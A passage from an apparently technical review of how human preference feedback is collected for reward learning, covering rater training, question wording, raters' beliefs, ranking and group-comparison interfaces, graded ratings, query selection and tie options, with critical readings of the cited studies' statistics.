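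The regret group had the same practice pairs but learned a different quantity, the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both paths in a pair started from the same place, so the path with the higher total always had the lower regret.

Each person then judged 50 pairs on a map that wasn't used in the practice. The groups also answered different questions. One trained group answered "Which path has the highest score so far?", the other answered a similar question about the biggest possible final score, and the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The results therefore show the combined effect of training and a literal question. A trained group that answered the control group's question would have shown how much the training contributed.

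People trained in partial return gave answers that fitted regret worse than the control group's did, so training had changed their reading. The researchers also considered whether training had only taught people the game's rewards better, but that should have made their answers fit both readings better.

The gain for regret is less certain than the gain for partial return. The significance tests treat all answers as independent, although each person gave 50. If stable differences between people accounted for 5% of the variation in answers, the standard error of the regret gain would rise from about 3 percentage points to about 5, and the 6.6-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gain for partial return would still be significant.

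Screening also affected the groups unequally. The researchers dropped and replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, in which case the remaining control group is unusually capable and the comparison understates the benefit. With so few people, the imbalance could also be due to chance.

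### More conformity, worse driving

After training in partial return, raters followed the assumed reading much more closely, but the program learned worse driving from their answers. This seems to be because only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a path that ended early, and a program that assumes partial return needs some such paths to learn that moves carry a penalty. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached its destination early, with answers calculated from the true reward, near-optimal driving became more frequent at every training set size.

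A program that assumed partial return even did well with answers from people trained in regret, perhaps because such answers already point towards the destination. So training raters to match an algorithm's assumption is not enough if the clips lack what the algorithm needs under that assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training interventions led to better-aligned reward functions, but their results for partial return contradict this.

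Raters trained in partial return only partly agreed with the rule they were applying, giving it an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained in regret gave their rule an average of 6.3.

### Carrying the training to a new game

A company can train raters on a game with known scores, but it needs their judgments about other tasks. In the first follow-up, people had the same delivery-van training and then judged a spaceship on its way to Earth. The researchers taught them the new game's rewards, which differed from the old ones. For example, an ordinary move lost 5 points rather than 1, and the worst ending lost 100 rather than 50.

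The partial-return training carried over, with conformity at 86% compared with 60% in the control group. The evidence for this difference is less clear than the summary of results suggests, because the summary lists the p-value as below 0.01 and the appendix gives 0.049. The regret training had no detectable effect on conformity (p = 0.94).

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that working out regret after learning two games was too tiring. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group did (2.4 compared with 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and felt less able to work out the quantity it had learned (4.6 compared with 6.0). But 2.4 is near the easy end, so difficulty with the calculation seems a better explanation than exhaustion. Training also had less room to improve answers, because 73% of the control group's answers already matched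 regret. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, but haven't tested this.

The program still learned better driving from the regret-trained group's answers than from the control group's. If conformity didn't change, the better result must have another cause, which may be chance differences between the participants, since each group had ten people.

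This test is closer to practice than the previous one, but raters still learned the new game's rewards before judging it. Someone judging a real overtaking manoeuvre has no set of known rewards for calculating a running score.

### Rewording the question

The third intervention changed only the question shown to raters. The version meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the version meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control group again saw "Which path do you prefer?"

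The researchers chose the wording by voting among themselves. Rejected candidates included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" and "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" They tested two plausible wordings on raters but not these, so another wording might work better.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised conformity with partial return by about 10 points (p = 0.016), but allowing for differences between raters, as above, would make this result uncertain too. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect on conformity (p = 0.71), which was a point lower than in the control group. The program learned near-optimal driving more often from both reworded groups than from the control group. For the decision-making question, this is again an improvement without a detectable change in conformity.

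The decision-making question may have had little room to change answers, because most answers to the neutral question already matched regret. In the control groups of the training and rewording experiments, 69% and 70% of answers matched regret, while only 54% and 55% matched partial return. The two groups were different people judging largely the same pairs, so the close agreement is reassuring. Even people asked about immediate outcomes took account of where the van ended up.

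In the second follow-up, some squares were tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was worth the risk far from the destination but not near it. Chance makes regret and change in expected return differ, so the researchers tested a question aimed at each. To elicit regret, they asked one group about decision-making. To elicit change in expected return, they asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending to make people think about where the van ended up. Neither question significantly moved answers towards its target, and the second significantly moved them towards regret instead. The researchers had misjudged how people would understand that question, which they discovered only because they knew the reward.

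### What raters think the car can do

The regret formula assumes that the car drives perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead judge a decision by how well they expect this particular car to drive, and its model replaces perfect driving in the formula with that expectation.

Suppose two raters watch the same successful overtaking and want the same things from a car. Both value overtaking the van at 2 more than waiting if the car gets back into its lane cleanly, and subtract 40 if it botches the return. The rater who expects one botched return in a hundred sees an advantage of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and at β = 1 she picks overtaking 83% of the time. The rater who expects one in ten sees a disadvantage of 2 and picks it 12% of the time.

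Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect choices about driving. Before judging anything, one group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The first two groups then wrote down which skills the car should learn.

Everyone judged 15 pairs of clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. All the driving was legal. Both cars in a pair followed the same route for the same time, but one drove to save time and the other drove more cautiously. In one pair, a car stays behind a slow driver and gets only to the start of a bridge, while the other overtakes and gets near the far end. The clips appeared next to each other in random order. The answer form used labels to show which side a person preferred, and it avoided arrows and the words "left", "right", "first"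 and "second" so as not to suggest an order. The researchers didn't compare this form with an ordinary one, so its effect is unknown, but using it takes no extra effort.

People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person, or about 66% against 34% if there were no ties. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.23 and p = 0.85), so these results don't show that a single video of bad driving changes answers compared with no video.

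Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of them to get three groups of 46. They then analysed only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence, arguing that low confidence on online platforms often means someone has stopped paying attention. This filter could itself create a difference between groups. Suppose two groups both favour the cautious car in half the pairs, but the crash video makes the people who watch it surer of their cautious answers, so that they are extremely confident in 60% of those and 40% of the others. Then 60% of the answers kept from that group would be cautious, even though nobody had changed a choice. Repeating the analysis with all answers would show whether this happened.

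It is also unclear whether beliefs about the car caused the shift. The language model GPT-4 scored the written comments for safety, and the scores were lower after the crash video, but people who have just watched a crash will naturally mention safety. The video may instead have made crashes in general more vivid. That would fit another result: among participants who said they wouldn't ride in a self-driving car, the largest group had seen the crash video. A control group that watches a different car crash could help separate the two explanations.

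### Which belief raters should have

Dandekar and colleagues argue that the ideal belief for training is an accurate one about what the car can achieve once it has learned from the answers. If the trained car will fail at one in ten returns to its lane, raters who assume it will drive perfectly will teach it to overtake when it should wait. For a simplified case with error-free answers about single moves, the researchers prove that a rater who misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ can reduce the trained policy's expected return by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each future step. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 100δ, so the guarantee still allows a large loss.

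They also simulated raters and a clumsy agent on a small grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were subject to random error, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four error rates, but at an error rate of 10%, raters who wrongly assumed perfect control did better, with 3.1 compared with 1.5.

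Raters trained in regret learn to consider the "biggest possible final score", which means assuming flawless driving after the clip. That assumption suits a van on a grid that goes wherever it is sent. But when a car has imperfect control, raters who learn the rule well may approve manoeuvres that the car can't finish safely.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations, or showing them footage of the current policy and updating that footage as training proceeds. But if the car swerves all over the road early in training, accurate footage will make raters more cautious than the finished car warrants.

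### Does steering change the preference itself?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. This is plausible in their game, because the researchers taught the rewards and could see that answers moved towards one reading. When people express their own preferences about driving, researchers have no taught reward to compare the answers with.

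Suppose a clip ends with the overtaking car still beside the van in the oncoming lane. When asked about immediate outcomes, 73% of raters choose overtaking over waiting, but only 27% do when asked about decision-making. One possible explanation is that raters value the same things in both cases. The time saved in the clip puts overtaking ahead by 1, and the second question leads them to subtract 2 for what they expect to happen next. Another is that raters judge only the clip both times, but the second question leads them to think like driving examiners and care more about the gap between vehicles, which changes +1 to −1. At β = 1, both explanations predict exactly these percentages. But a car trained on the values in the first explanation would overtake when the road ahead is clear, while a car trained on those in the second would also keep its distance from vehicles that pose no danger.

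The objection is more fundamental if raters construct their preferences while answering, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues they often do. The question then helps create the preference, so the claim that steering doesn't change the preference has no clear meaning.

The best reply is that no question is neutral. Even "Which path do you prefer?" drew answers that mostly matched regret, and raters who get no guidance each interpret the question in their own way, which the program can't detect. A stated rule at least gives the program a basis for interpreting the answers. On this view, telling raters to count only what happens in the clip is a convention, like asking for distances in metres.

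In the van example, a rater trained to judge by partial return has to prefer the overtaking clip as long as the car is ahead on points, even if the clip stops just before a lorry arrives. Her answer does no harm if the program assumes partial return and other clips show the collision. If no clip shows it, the program learns only that pulling out saves time. A rater free to use her own judgment would have signalled the danger by preferring the other clip.

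Designers can partly check whether rewording a question does more than switch raters between judging by partial return and judging by regret. The two measures agree on complete trips from the same start if nothing depends on chance, and a simulator can replay the van encounter until both cars have arrived. If answers to the two questions on complete trips still differ by more than raters' answers vary when the same question is repeated, the wording has changed what raters value or how they understand "better". Matching answers would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that raters' values also stay the same when a clip stops halfway.

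Steering raters' beliefs about the car is easier to defend, because those beliefs can be true or false. If raters are told that the car botches one return in fifty, test drives can confirm or refute the figure. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the footage is a representative sample of the current policy's behavior, including its failures. If a company showed only successful overtaking, raters would give bolder answers, and the reward model would reflect the company's choice of footage.

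### Preference collection as a survey

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from work on chatbots that raters' judgments are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. Their evidence includes experiments by Treiman and colleagues, in which people often adjusted their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. The driving study deliberately used this tendency by telling participants that their answers would improve a self-driving car, so that they would think about what the car might learn and not just rate the clips. All participants received this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

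Survey researchers test whether people understand a question in the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that "helpful", when applied to a chatbot, may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. "Better decision-making" could likewise mean legal, quick or considerate driving. Repeating a query won't reveal these differences if each rater sticks to one meaning. Asking raters to explain the question in their own words, or giving half of them an equivalent question in different words, might reveal them.

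If preference collection is a survey, its results also depend on instructions, training and exclusions that the finished dataset may not show. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and found that companies' current disclosures about human feedback give too little detail for outsiders to judge whose values a system reflects. In chatbot data analysed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The rewording experiment excluded 33 of its 60 participants, and the belief study's quality checks removed 113 of 259.

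## How many alternatives are shown at once, and which ones

A rater can compare driving clips two at a time, rank several from best to worst, choose between two groups of clips, or grade each clip separately. Researchers can convert any of these answers into pairwise preferences, and they often compare interfaces by counting the pairs. These counts can be misleading because one answer may produce a dozen pairs that all depend on the same judgment.

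### What one answer implies

When a rater ranks several clips, a program can derive one preference for each pair of clips, so a ranking of four clips gives six preferences and a ranking of K clips gives K(K − 1)/2. If she prefers a group of three clips to a group of four, and the program assumes that every clip in the first group beats every clip in the second, her answer gives 3 × 4 = 12 preferences.

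| Answer | Clips to watch | Pairs implied | Most pairs that one misplaced clip can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two clips | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank three clips | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank four clips | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Prefer a group of three to a group of four | 7 | up to 12 | 4 |
| Give seven clips seven different grades | 7 | 21 | 6 |

Pairs derived from the same answer are not independent. Four clips form six pairs, and judging each pair separately allows 64 possible sets of answers, but four clips can be ranked in only 24 ways. Once a ranking puts A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C adds no information.

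Programs often fit rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, write the probability that A comes first among three clips as

P(A first) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) + exp(R_C))

and multiply the probabilities of the successive choices. With two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. If three clips are worth 2, 1 and 0, the rater puts the best one first 67% of the time and then orders the other two correctly 73% of the time, so she gets the whole ranking right 49% of the time.

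Under this model, a ranking of three clips of equal value contains as much Fisher information as 2.3 separate comparisons, and a ranking of four contains as much as 3.8. A rater who watches four clips as two separate pairs makes only two comparisons, so ranking all four together nearly doubles the information per clip watched. This assumes that the rater is as careful with four clips as with two and doesn't need to rewatch any.

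A single rating mistake can also make several derived pairs wrong. If a rater overlooks an oncoming car and ranks the worst of four clips first, three of the six pairs are wrong. If a rater puts a bad clip in the preferred group of three, that can produce four wrong pairs.

A group preference can imply false pairs even when the rater is right. Suppose the three clips in one group are worth 5, 5 and 2, and the four clips in the other are worth 3 each. The first group is better on average, by 4 to 3, but its worst clip is worse than every clip in the other group, so four of the 12 derived pairs are false.

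### Ranking several clips

Dennler and colleagues had people rank three robot movements at a time, citing the limits of working memory. Participants clicked on boxes to watch the movements and dragged the boxes into order. In a pilot study, people had wanted to refer back to movements from earlier queries, so the researchers added a "Favorite" box where participants could keep one. Other researchers have had people rank racing trajectories, also three at a time.

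A program can also build a long ranking from pairwise answers. *HAPI* (2025) had people choose the stronger of two expressions on a robot's face, then used merge sort, a standard sorting method, to rank the images by strength of expression. Comparing every pair among 100 images would take 4,950 answers, while merge sort needs at most 573 because it skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier answers if the rater is consistent. Those skipped comparisons are the ones that could reveal cycles, so the ranking contains none even if the rater's judgments do. One wrong answer can also place an image ahead of several others that nobody compared it with.

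A program can fit a ranking as a whole or break it into pairs and treat each pair as a separate answer. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compared these methods using rankings from a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. Fitting the whole ranking appeared to help when it contained more candidates, though the paper cautions that the sample was small. On a button-pressing task, policies trained on whole rankings of four succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 38% for a pairwise version. The experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people can rank four clips reliably.

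Sets of three or more clips can also shift the inferred reward if some of them are nearly identical. Suppose a rater thinks waiting behind the van and overtaking it are equally good, and the interface shows one waiting clip and two almost identical overtaking clips. She may first choose between waiting and overtaking and then, if she chooses overtaking, pick one of its two clips at random. Waiting then comes first 50% of the time and each overtaking clip 25%. The Plackett-Luce model predicts that equally good clips would each come first 33% of the time, so the inferred reward for waiting is 0.69 higher than for overtaking. Collecting more answers won't correct this, but showing the clips in pairs would.

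### Choosing between groups

Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface for comparing whole groups of clips. Its exploration view shows all the clips from the current round of training in a circular chart. Software groups clips in which the robots move similarly, even if the clips differ in length. Each segment in the innermost ring is a single clip, and segments further out are groups. Clicking on an outer segment loads its clips into the comparison view, where the rater sees two groups of videos. She can remove clips or move them between groups before choosing the better group.

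Grey lines across the chart mark suggested comparisons, chosen because three differently initialised reward models disagree on them. Coloured lines show which comparisons the rater has already made and which side she preferred. The researchers left predicted rewards off the chart to avoid influencing her. The coloured lines could still influence her, since she may see that she has favoured one kind of movement and favour it again to be consistent.

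When a person preferred one group of clips to another, an earlier system by Zhang and colleagues recorded a preference for every possible pair between the two groups. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the trained policies often got stuck at mediocre solutions. Their program therefore draws only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, with each clip appearing at least once. If a person prefers a group of three clips to a group of four, the program records four preferences instead of 12.

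Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the interface in a simulation with three kinds of artificial rater, six tasks and five training runs per task. One rater compared pairs the program selected, another compared groups the program selected, and the third selected its own groups, standing in for a person exploring the chart. The researchers report that the self-selecting rater led to policies with a 69.34% higher average return than the pairwise rater (p = 0.009).

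The 69.34% gain is an average over six tasks, which the researchers first put on a common scale, and it doesn't describe a typical task. They also report gains of 41.3% for program-selected groups over pairs and 28.04% for self-selected groups over program-selected ones. These two gains add up to exactly 69.34%. Proportional gains over different baselines would compound instead of adding, so the figures are probably differences on the common scale. In the original units, the self-selecting rater's advantage over the pairwise rater ranged from about 1% in the two easiest tasks to more than sixfold in Walker, a simulated two-legged robot.

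The self-selecting rater also had an unrealistic advantage because it used the true average rewards to find useful groups. People can look for clips that range from bad to good, but they can't see the true rewards.

The raters had supplied an average of 400 preferences with pairs, 690 with self-selected groups and 1,209 with program-selected groups. When the researchers used the same number of preferences from each method, program-selected groups led to significantly worse policies than pairs, with an average score of about 0 compared with 0.58. Self-selected groups scored 0.92, but their advantage over pairs was not significant (p = 0.078). At least in this simulation, a preference derived from program-selected groups was less useful than one from a separate comparison.

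### Ten experts and 86.7% more preferences

Kompatscher and colleagues then asked ten people who work with reinforcement learning to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Participants prioritized movement to the right and used height to break ties. After 30 minutes of practice, they used the group and pair interfaces for 21 minutes each, with the order balanced across participants. Nine of the ten gave more preferences with groups, and the average increase was 86.7%. The error rate, measured against the known reward, was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs.

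For every 100 preferences from pairs, 13 of which were wrong, the group interface produced about 187, of which 20 were wrong. The program generated these 187 preferences by drawing pairs from the groups, so people did not make 86.7% more decisions. If the larger group typically held four clips, the 187 preferences came from about 47 decisions.

If all 187 preferences were independent, the group interface would supply about 2.1 times as much information in the same time. But each group decision yields four preferences, and if those four together provide only as much information as 1.9 independent comparisons, the advantage disappears. The experiment didn't measure how much information each group decision provided.

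The lower error rate is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that people make fewer mistakes with groups because misjudging one clip matters less when several similar ones are on screen. But participants found about a third of their comparisons by exploring the chart, and some of these may have been easier than the pairs the program selected for the other interface. Having people judge the same clips in both formats would separate the two explanations.

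The group interface produced the better policy for seven of the ten participants. If the interfaces were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about 34% of the time (two-sided sign test). The average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the researchers say the sample is too small to claim significance. In the news item *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) describes the simulated robots as performing up to 60% better and mentions the limited number of participants.

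Participants found the group interface more efficient and useful, but they rated the pairwise interface easier to use. The participant who achieved the best policy overall said comparing groups was more mentally demanding than comparing pairs. The researchers recommend the group interface for trained, attentive users and fewer than about 200 clips per round. Ordinary raters might not do as well, since all the participants were experts and a careless group decision makes several preferences unreliable at once.

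### Grading one clip at a time

100 ratings require 100 clips, while 100 pairwise comparisons require 200. If the rater uses five grades equally often, her 100 ratings also imply an order for 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The other 950 pairs are left unordered because both clips have the same grade.

Kharyal and colleagues developed a method called R4 that uses only the order of the grades, so it doesn't assume that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good". R4 repeatedly draws one clip from each grade, ranks those clips by the reward model's predictions, and adjusts the model to bring the predicted ranks closer to the grades.

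Eight people graded clips of Hopper, Reacher (a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target), or both. They chose their own scales and could extend them, for example by giving −1 to a clip worse than their previous zero. They could also replay or skip clips. For each person and task, the researchers trained reward models on 100 of that person's ratings. Hopper's average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with an older method that learns from ratings (p = 0.0055). R4 also did better on Reacher (p = 0.0047).

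Participants used between 4 and 12 grades, and some put only one clip in a grade. R4 needs a clip from every grade, so it uses that one clip in every draw. If the rater misjudged the clip, the mistake has far more influence than it would in a grade with many clips.

People often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that human ratings capture preferences missing from the task's own reward, but careless rating or changing standards would produce the same pattern. Researchers would need to show people the same clips again to distinguish these explanations.

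Raters' standards vary because grades have no fixed meaning. Suppose a strict rater gives waiting a 4 and overtaking a 3, while a lenient rater gives them a 6 and a 5. Both prefer waiting, but a program that pools their ratings would rank the lenient rater's overtaking clip above the strict rater's waiting clip.

The same thing can happen over one session. If the first 20 Hopper clips nearly all show falls, a rater may give a single hop a top grade, then give the same clip a middling grade after seeing longer runs of hops. Kharyal and colleagues discuss this as response shift, a term from research on patients' quality of life. R4 can tolerate random errors in grades as long as better clips still get higher grades on average. That condition can fail if the later clips are better but the rater has become stricter.

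Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater's leniency, t, cancels out:

(R_A + t) − (R_B + t) = R_A − R_B

But for the same reason, comparisons don't establish an absolute scale. A rater who compares two crashes can say which is worse but not that both are unacceptable, and her answer would look the same if both clips showed good driving. Comparisons also don't protect against every change in standards. If she starts to care more about clearance and less about speed, her preference between the same two clips may reverse.

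It remains unclear whether ratings or comparisons give more information per minute, since the human trial had no comparison group. Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a seven-point scale, but this doesn't show that rating was easier than comparing. In simulation, Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against methods that learn from preferences. R4 learned significantly faster than all of them in three of six tasks and reached higher returns in four. The simulated raters graded clips by their true return. To imitate how people adjust their standards, the program merged low grades and added new ones as the robot improved, but real people's standards may change in a less orderly way.

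### Informative pairs that look the same

The choice of clips matters in every format. A pair that a program scores as highly informative may be impossible for a person to judge. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot whose owner might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the owner to compare 4.9 with 5.1 would halve that range, but no one can see the difference.

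The paper traces the problem to volume removal, the approach that Sadigh and colleagues had used to select queries. For two clips, volume removal looks for the pair with the highest value of

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of each answer, averaged over all the reward functions that are still possible. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely. Two identical clips always get this score, even though the answer reveals nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* argues that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at some other pair.

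The paper's alternative, information gain, also considers whether the rater can answer:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known

Both terms are in bits, where 1 means an even split and 0 means certainty. In every row of the table except the first, half of the possible reward functions favour A and half favour B. In the first row, the clips are identical.

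| Pair | How often the rater picks her preferred clip | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | No preference | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Barely different clips | 55% | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |
| Clearly different clips | 95% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal gives the three pairs the same score, while information gain scores the last much higher. Information gain can also include a penalty for each query, such as the time it takes to answer. The program then stops asking when every remaining query's penalty outweighs the information it is expected to provide.

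To test the two methods, the researchers recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, one of which was driving, and 12 for a task with a physical robot. For each task, participants answered 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method each query came from. Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart with these queries. When they later saw a trajectory optimised for each learned reward, they preferred the one whose reward was learned from information-gain queries (p < 0.05).

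That last result matters most because it suggests that the easier queries also led to better behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports a comparison with the same tasks and the same 15 queries per method, so it may not be independent confirmation.

### Clips that differ and improve

Choosing clips to maximize information gain has a drawback late in training. The program selects clips that its current reward estimate scores about equally. Dennler and colleagues show that once the estimate is nearly right, these clips can be easy to tell apart but all mediocre. The person keeps seeing poor behaviour and may think the robot isn't learning.

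The method draws many candidate movements similar to those the person has ranked highly, sorts them into clusters, and shows the movement at the centre of each cluster. This shifts the queries towards better behaviour while keeping the options distinct. In simulations with four adjustable features, choosing queries by information gain alone estimated preferences more accurately, with an average alignment of 0.93 compared with 0.88. With 32 features, the new method was more accurate, with an average alignment of 0.52 compared with 0.37.

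The researchers then had 14 people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions. Participants rated the new method 5.50 for ease of use on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.87 for a version without the clustering step (p = 0.016). Information gain scored 5.13, which was not significantly lower than the new method, but participants found that the robot adapted to them more with the new method. The study measured participants' opinions of the process, not how accurately they ranked the movements.

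Clips can be distinct without being relevant. For example, one choice in Katz and colleagues' work was between crashing repeatedly and driving backwards off the road. Distinct clips can still be useful early on for showing raters the range of behaviour, as in FARPLS.

### Changing the scene to reveal a trade-off

In some scenes, a designer can't learn what she wants to know from any pair of clips. For example, if the oncoming lane is empty, overtaking a van saves time at no risk, so every sensible rater chooses it. To learn how much risk a rater would accept to save ten seconds, the designer needs a scene with an approaching car.

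*CRED* automates the search for such scenes. It samples reward functions that fit the answers so far, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. It repeats this in different versions of the environment, for example with different surfaces on a delivery robot's possible routes, and shows the most informative pair overall.

In simulations, the correlation between CRED's estimated rewards and the true ones was 0.998 in a lunar-landing game, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in a navigation task. A user study with 25 people covered the tabletop and navigation tasks. The researchers told participants to avoid moving a robot arm over electronics and to keep a delivery robot off asphalt roads. They compared CRED with two other ways of choosing queries. One used random trajectories in random scenes, and the other used a fixed scene and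 trajectories based on the program's current best guess, with some random variation.

| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Best guess in a fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the taught reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the taught reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of comparison (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
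| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except its lead over random queries in tabletop accuracy. Participants answered only six queries per task with each method, so these results mainly show how well CRED works with few answers.

The correlations depend partly on weights that participants never saw. In the tabletop task, the researchers gave passing over electronics a weight of −2 and path length a weight of −1, but told participants only to avoid electronics. A participant who followed this instruction and accepted longer detours than the weights imply would lower the measured accuracy without making a mistake. The interface showed trajectories as arrows on a picture of the scene, so the study doesn't test whether people can make the same comparisons from video.

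Random queries performed well in the navigation simulation, but people found them harder to interpret. The trajectories in these queries didn't have to reach the goal, which gave the program more variety to learn from and made no difference to a simulated rater. But when a robot wanders off, a person has to work out what it was supposed to be doing before judging whether its route was better. A query-selection method that has succeeded only with simulated raters may therefore fail with human ones.

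## Ties, strength of preference and stated reasons

When an interface offers only "A" and "B", it doesn't record whether the rater thought the clips were about equal, how much better the winner was, or what made it better. A near-tie between two cautious drives is recorded the same way as a choice between a clean pass and a collision. Designers can collect the missing information with a tie button, a slider, a list of features or a text box. These can slow the rater down, and some may change what she prefers.

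### A choice model with ties

*Asking Easy Questions* adds a threshold, δ, to the Bradley-Terry formula. It stands for the smallest difference in reward that a rater can perceive. With d for the difference R_A − R_B, and β set to 1:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

In effect, the rater perceives d plus random noise and reports a tie if the result is within δ of zero. When δ = 0, there are no ties and the model reduces to the ordinary formula.

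The table applies this model, with δ = 1, to 100 answers comparing waiting behind the van (A) with overtaking it (B). The last column gives the difference that a program infers if it uses the tie model for answers with ties and the Bradley-Terry formula for forced choices.

| True difference | What raters do | Waiting | Overtaking | Tie | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Use the tie button honestly | 31 | 23 | 46 | 0.2 |
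| 0.2 | Have no tie button and flip a coin when undecided | 54 | 46 | – | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | Have no tie button and pick waiting when undecided | 77 | 23 | – | 1.2 |
| 3 | Use the tie button honestly | 88 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | Click "tie" on a fifth of queries without watching | 70 | 1 | 28 | 1.9 |
| 3 | Have no tie button and click at random on a fifth of queries | 85 | 15 | – | 1.7 |

In the near-tie, forcing a choice turns 46 of the 100 labels into coin flips. The Fisher information per answer falls from 0.29 to 0.15, so the program needs nearly twice as many answers for the same precision. Splitting each tie evenly between the clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, preserves almost all the information in this case without the full tie model, but it also shrinks the inferred difference to 0.16.

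Undecided raters who choose at random only add noise, but those who pick waiting "to be on the safe side" shift the inferred difference by exactly δ, from 0.2 to 1.2. Collecting more answers or randomising which side each option appears on will not correct that shift.

The weakness of a tie button is that it gives raters who want to finish a quick, plausible answer. If raters click it on a fifth of queries without watching, a difference of 3 looks like 1.9. Removing the button doesn't help if the same people then click a side at random, so the button does harm mainly if it tempts more people to stop watching. Designers can check for careless ties by mixing in pairs with an obvious winner. Pairs of identical clips wouldn't catch these raters, because a tie is the correct answer for those pairs.

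### Whether undecided people really guess

Perception researchers disagree about whether people without a clear preference have any leaning. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) argues that undecided people guess, and that their guesses favour one response. It recommends adding a third answer for indecision. In the paper's simulations, this gave more accurate estimates than a forced choice, and a reanalysis of published human data illustrates the advantages.

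*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* found evidence against an undecided zone. It fitted models with and without the zone to 19 sets of people's perceptual choices, and the model without it did better in 18. If people always have a faint leaning, a forced choice still records it. The Fisher information for the near-tie is then 0.25 without a tie button, so adding the button raises it by only about 16%.

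Studies of image quality have also produced mixed results. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), people who had to choose between an uncompressed and a compressed image picked the uncompressed one 66.8% of the time, while a rating scale was significantly worse at detecting such small differences. Of the four methods Mantiuk compared, forced choice between pairs had the smallest measurement variance and took the least time. But *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding a "not sure" option helped in a large crowdsourcing experiment. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) offered the same option because an earlier evaluation had found that it reduced stress and fatigue.

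Two drives can look very different and still be equally good, because one is faster and the other safer, whereas two images usually tie because nobody can see a difference. Ties between visibly different drives are valuable because they help show how much weight each quality should get. If overtaking gains two points on speed and loses three on clearance, the program can infer from a tie that three times the weight for clearance roughly equals twice the weight for speed. Discarding ambiguous pairs from a driving dataset loses this information. An interface should therefore offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers.

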